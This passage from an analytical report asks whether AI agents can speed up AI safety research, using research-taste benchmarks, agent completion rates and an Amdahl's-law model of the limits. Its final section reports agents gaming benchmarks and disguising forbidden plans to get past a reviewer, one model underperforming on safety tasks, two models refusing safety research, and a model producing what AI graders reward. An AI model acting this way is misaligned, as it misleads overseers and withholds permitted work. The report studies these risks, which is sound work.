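Models are much less reliable at judging research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to rate 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers rated each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

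The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that other experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time. Almost all the other models did no better than guessing could explain, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest on general tests of agents.

With so few pairs, a model's score could be off by about ten points either way. Some of the errors look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that models were sensitive to the order of the two proposals and gave too much weight to how well each answered the question that had prompted it. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

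The human figure also warrants some caution. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Discussion increased agreement, but the 77% applies only to cases where a researcher was confident and saw a large difference. The models had no discussion stage, and the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. A program that relies on a few hundred expert judges should therefore get several opinions on any important decision.

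*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests a different skill, coming up with research ideas. Its benchmark gives models the literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with papers published in 2026. Six models produced more than 90,000 proposals, which covered similar tasks and methods to those papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts rated ideas without knowing which came from AI, the AI ideas fell furthest behind the human ones on chance of success. AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so they were probably weak rather than good ideas that people had missed.

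Test results are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on experimental research taste. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that test may mostly measure how well a model designs experiments, and that some answers may have leaked. Even so, he doubts that poor research taste will hold back automated AI research for long. Planners should probably treat weak judgment as a limit for 2027 and prepare for that limit to disappear.

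### How much agents finish at the AI companies

The November installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of work, though not safety research specifically. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The share was 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

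Success also depends heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models.

In the September installment, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

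Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request, under supervision. By its estimate, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

None of these figures measures how many researchers agents can replace. A survey of 101 people at OpenAI came closer, finding that the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the cut also lasted three months, agents would have to raise the remaining people's output by at least two thirds to make up for it. But people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

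The median OpenAI researcher's AI agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is twice the $300,000 assumed earlier for a researcher-year. Giving 1,390 safety researchers the same amount of usage would cost $834 million a year.

### The ceiling on speed-up

Even very fast agents can raise a researcher's output only so far, because the work that stays human takes as long as before. If h is the share of today's work that people must still do, and the rest gets done s times faster, then

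rise in output per person = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the share of work that humans still do limits how much agents can raise output. If that share is a fifth, output can rise at most fivefold, even if agents do everything else instantly.

In the running example, trend growth gives the field 1,390 researchers at the end of 2029. To match 6,200 people at today's output, each would have to produce about 4.5 times as much. If people still have to do a fifth of the work, agents must do the rest about 33 times faster. In a 40-hour week, people would still spend eight hours on their part, and agents would have to cut the other 32 hours to about one. If people have to do three tenths of the work, the field would need at least 1,860 researchers to match 6,200, however fast the agents are, so 1,390 would not be enough.

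| Share that stays human | Highest possible rise in output | Speed-up 1,390 people need on the rest | People needed if the rest is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 7 times | 1,180 |
| 20% | 5-fold | 33 times | 1,740 |
| 30% | 3.3-fold | Out of reach | 2,290 |
| 50% | 2-fold | Out of reach | 3,410 |

A researcher can run several agents at once and do something else in the meantime, so an agent doesn't have to work 33 times as fast as a person. The gain depends on how much of the researcher's own time the delegated work still takes. If people still do a fifth of the work, they can spend at most 3% as long checking and correcting a delegated task as they would have spent doing it, or less than two minutes per hour of work. If checking takes 10% as long, the human share rises to 28% and the ceiling falls from 5 to 3.6.

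Failed tasks also take up time. If people had to redo every task the agents failed, OpenAI's 46% success rate would yield only about a 1.6-fold gain, even if agents attempted four-fifths of the work and took no time. That estimate is too pessimistic, since many tasks succeed after a little help, but it shows that a 46% success rate is well short of what a 4.5-fold gain would require.

The target is easier to meet if the planner counts work done before the deadline instead of people employed on the last day. The crash program would do about 7,900 researcher-years of work by the end of 2029, and a field growing on trend would do about 3,200, so output per person in the smaller field has to average only 2.5 times today's to match the program. If humans still do a fifth of the work, AI agents have to make the rest go about four times faster, or about seven times faster if humans do three tenths.

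This assumes the gain starts in January 2027. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If safety researchers gain nothing from agents until then, their output must be 3.3 times today's for the remaining 21 months, which is about the maximum possible if humans still have to do three tenths of the work. Agents would also make additional researchers more productive, so faster agents alone are not a reason to stop hiring.

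### Which research speeds up first

Faster safety research does not help if capabilities research speeds up just as much, because the deadline moves closer. If agents double the speed of both, a deadline three years away becomes 18 months away, and the field gets the same amount done before it as it would have without agents.

Capabilities research may already be speeding up. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past on tasks with clear goals (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. At that rate, three years of progress at the old pace would take about 19 months.

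One forecast scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on how soon AI is expected to accelerate them. The scores were based on seven factors, including how much insight the work needs, how much it depends on computing power, and how easily researchers can tell whether an idea has worked. Capabilities research averaged 6.5 out of ten and safety research 5.2, with higher scores meaning earlier acceleration.

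Building the software that lets models act as agents scored highest, at 7.4, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.0. Three areas of safety research scored higher than research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which needs a lot of computing. They were interpretability, testing for dangerous abilities, and AI control, which tries to limit the harm a misaligned model could do.

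The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and averaged personal judgments with chatbot ratings, so the exact scores deserve little weight. The reasoning behind them is more useful. Capabilities researchers usually have a metric for whether a change helped, while many safety researchers do not.

A commenter argued that this advantage will shrink. Once models can do tasks that take a week, measuring an improvement may also take a week, whereas much safety research can still be done with short tests. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research may need longer tests too. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but more serious failures may appear only when a model works for days. Both could be right about different failures, so the safety work with short experiments will probably speed up first.

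Companies could change the order by giving safety teams each new model before anyone uses it for capabilities research. The forecaster suggested a month's head start. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait would provide about half that if its safety teams had full access during it.

### Fewer beginners or more people now

Organizations that MATS interviewed expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more for people with good research judgment who can direct AI systems. Experienced engineers also got more out of coding agents because they noticed badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and someone had to rewrite it later. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

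On this view, a crash program should look for fewer, more senior people. But the field is already short of such supervisors, and many of them learned to judge research by doing the junior work that agents would take over. Losing that training matters less if the deadline is 2029, since few beginners hired in 2027 would be ready to judge research by then. If the deadline turns out to be 2035, a field that stopped training beginners in 2027 would badly need the experienced researchers they could have become.

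One could also conclude the opposite, that the field needs more people now, because agents cannot start until someone has prepared the work. Chen and colleagues' agents had nothing to improve without a benchmark, and methods they developed against a single benchmark did not work well elsewhere. People therefore had to find or build several benchmarks for each failure and validate them extensively. They will also have to replace benchmarks that become too easy. Other useful preparation includes deliberately training models to misbehave, writing detailed project plans and publishing records of failed experiments.

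Suppose, for illustration, that preparing one failure takes two researcher-years. Preparing 500 would take 1,000 researcher-years, nearly a third of all the work the field would do by the end of 2029 under trend growth. The timing matters even more than the total, because agents could work for two and a half years on a problem ready in mid-2027 but for only a few weeks on one ready in December 2029.

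Hiring several hundred people in 2027 to build tests and checks is reasonable on either view, as long as enough of them are experienced. Adding about 3,000 people in 2029, the last year of the running example, is hard to defend on either view. By then, agents will probably be better than ever at the tasks beginners do, and there will be little time left to prepare new people.

### Work that nobody can score

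The main objection to relying on agents is that people cannot trust agents' work when they cannot measure it. Even with benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

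Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and others argue that automated research can be dangerous when it depends on human judgment, because people may overlook the agents' mistakes. In scalable oversight, for example, an agent could produce a convincing method with a hidden flaw, and researchers might then use it to oversee a much more powerful system.

Checking AI-generated work takes time even in mathematics. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated results on October 6, 2026, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A mathematician can find a sign error by following the proof, but an argument that a model is safe may depend on assumptions about the model's behavior that nobody can test yet.

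The agents might also hold back deliberately. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with the research. More recently, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Whatever the reason, a model that is good at capabilities research may be less useful for safety than its benchmark scores suggest.

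Using a second AI system to check the first would save human time, but it helps only if the checker is hard to fool. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

If people must do all the hard-to-measure work themselves, and that work exceeds about 22% of safety research, 1,390 people cannot match the output of 6,200, even if AI agents do everything else instantly and flawlessly. Where people do delegate such work, a program could hide known mistakes in some of the agents' results, then record how many the reviewers find and how long they take. Planners could then use these measurements, instead of a guess, to estimate how much work checking takes.
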